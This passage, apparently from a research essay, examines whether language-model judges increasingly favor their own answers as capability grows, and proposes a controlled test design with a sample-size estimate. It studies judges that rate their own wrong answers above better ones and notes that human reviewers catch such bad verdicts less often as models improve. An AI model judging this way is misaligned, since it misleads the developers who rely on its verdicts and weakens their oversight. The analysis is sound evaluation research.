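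Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, which mainly supports the harm claim. If the judge and its rival make the same mistake, the judge has no better answer to reject, so it may even give fewer bad verdicts against the rival. But when models' errors are more similar, a second judge is also less likely to catch the mistake.

People's declining ability to check the work also bears on the harm claim. In the talk slides *Self-Preference Undermines LM Evaluation*, Feng argues that human supervision becomes harder as models improve and that training can amplify self-preference, but the slides don't measure either trend. A simple calculation shows why harder supervision matters. If people catch 80 percent of the weak judge's bad verdicts, 3.2 percent of all its verdicts are bad and go uncorrected. If they catch only 30 percent of the strong judge's bad verdicts,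 that share rises to 4.2 percent, even though the strong judge makes far fewer mistakes.

Chen, Wei and colleagues suggest sending people the questions a judge is most likely to fail on. This is sensible where developers know which questions those are. They note that reliable human answers are hardest to obtain for the complex tasks that most need AI oversight.

### Arguments against growth

Better judgment of quality is evidence against the frequency claim, at least when the rivals stay the same. A judge can wrongly favor its own answer only when that answer is worse, so if its answer is worse in 10 percent of pairs, at most 10 percent of its verdicts can have this error, however strong its bias.

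Training against bias could weaken the claim that self-favoring grows with capability. For example, a developer could train a judge on cases where an external check has shown the judge's own answer to be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on equal-quality answers show that a capable model need not favor itself, but they don't show that this kind of training was the reason. Such training could also overcorrect, making the judge underrate its own good answers.

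Anthropic measured near-zero label effects in several recent Claude models. This is also evidence against the strength claim, but only for bias that comes from a stated identity. In the medical experiment, naming the authors reduced Claude Opus 5's bias by only about 0.1 places, to 0.88.

### What a good test would hold fixed

The within-family comparisons may not hold for the models of late 2026. The largest judge that Chen, Wei and colleagues tested had 72 billion parameters, and most of its verdicts were a single letter with no reasoning. Newer systems often reason at length, and their developers may have trained them specifically as judges. The medical experiment is recent, but it had no external check on which answers were best.

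A better test would compare models from one family that differ in capability but had similar training. They would get the same instructions and amount of reasoning, see no author names, and judge the same rival answers. An answer key would determine which answers were right. Each judge's wrong answers would be matched with answers from another source that made the same mistakes and were equally well written.

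No single set of questions can test both frequency and strength well. If every judge answers the same questions, the strongest judge will give few wrong answers, and they will mostly be the hardest ones to catch. If researchers give it harder questions to get more wrong answers, they can no longer compare how often the judges err. A fair test would therefore measure frequency on one common set of questions, and strength only on questions that the weak and strong judges had answered wrongly in the same way.

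Researchers should also report results for right and wrong answers separately. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found that they favored their own answers more strongly, on average, when those answers were wrong. As a model improves and makes fewer mistakes, its average preference for its own answers could therefore fall even if it favors its wrong answers as strongly as before.

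Such tests require more questions when the models are strong, because strong models give fewer wrong answers. Suppose the difference between a judge's verdicts on its own answer and on the stand-in has a standard deviation of 50 points across questions. Researchers would then need about 400 wrong answers from each of two judges to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference in excess between them. A model that fails 5 percent of questions would have to answer about 8,000 to produce that many wrong answers.

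Testing the harm claim requires human reviewers as well as models. Reviewers with the same time and tools could check random samples of verdicts from the weak and strong judges. The researchers would know the correct answers to the questions being judged, but the reviewers wouldn't. The researchers would then count the bad verdicts that the reviewers missed and estimate the damage each would have done if a developer had acted on it.
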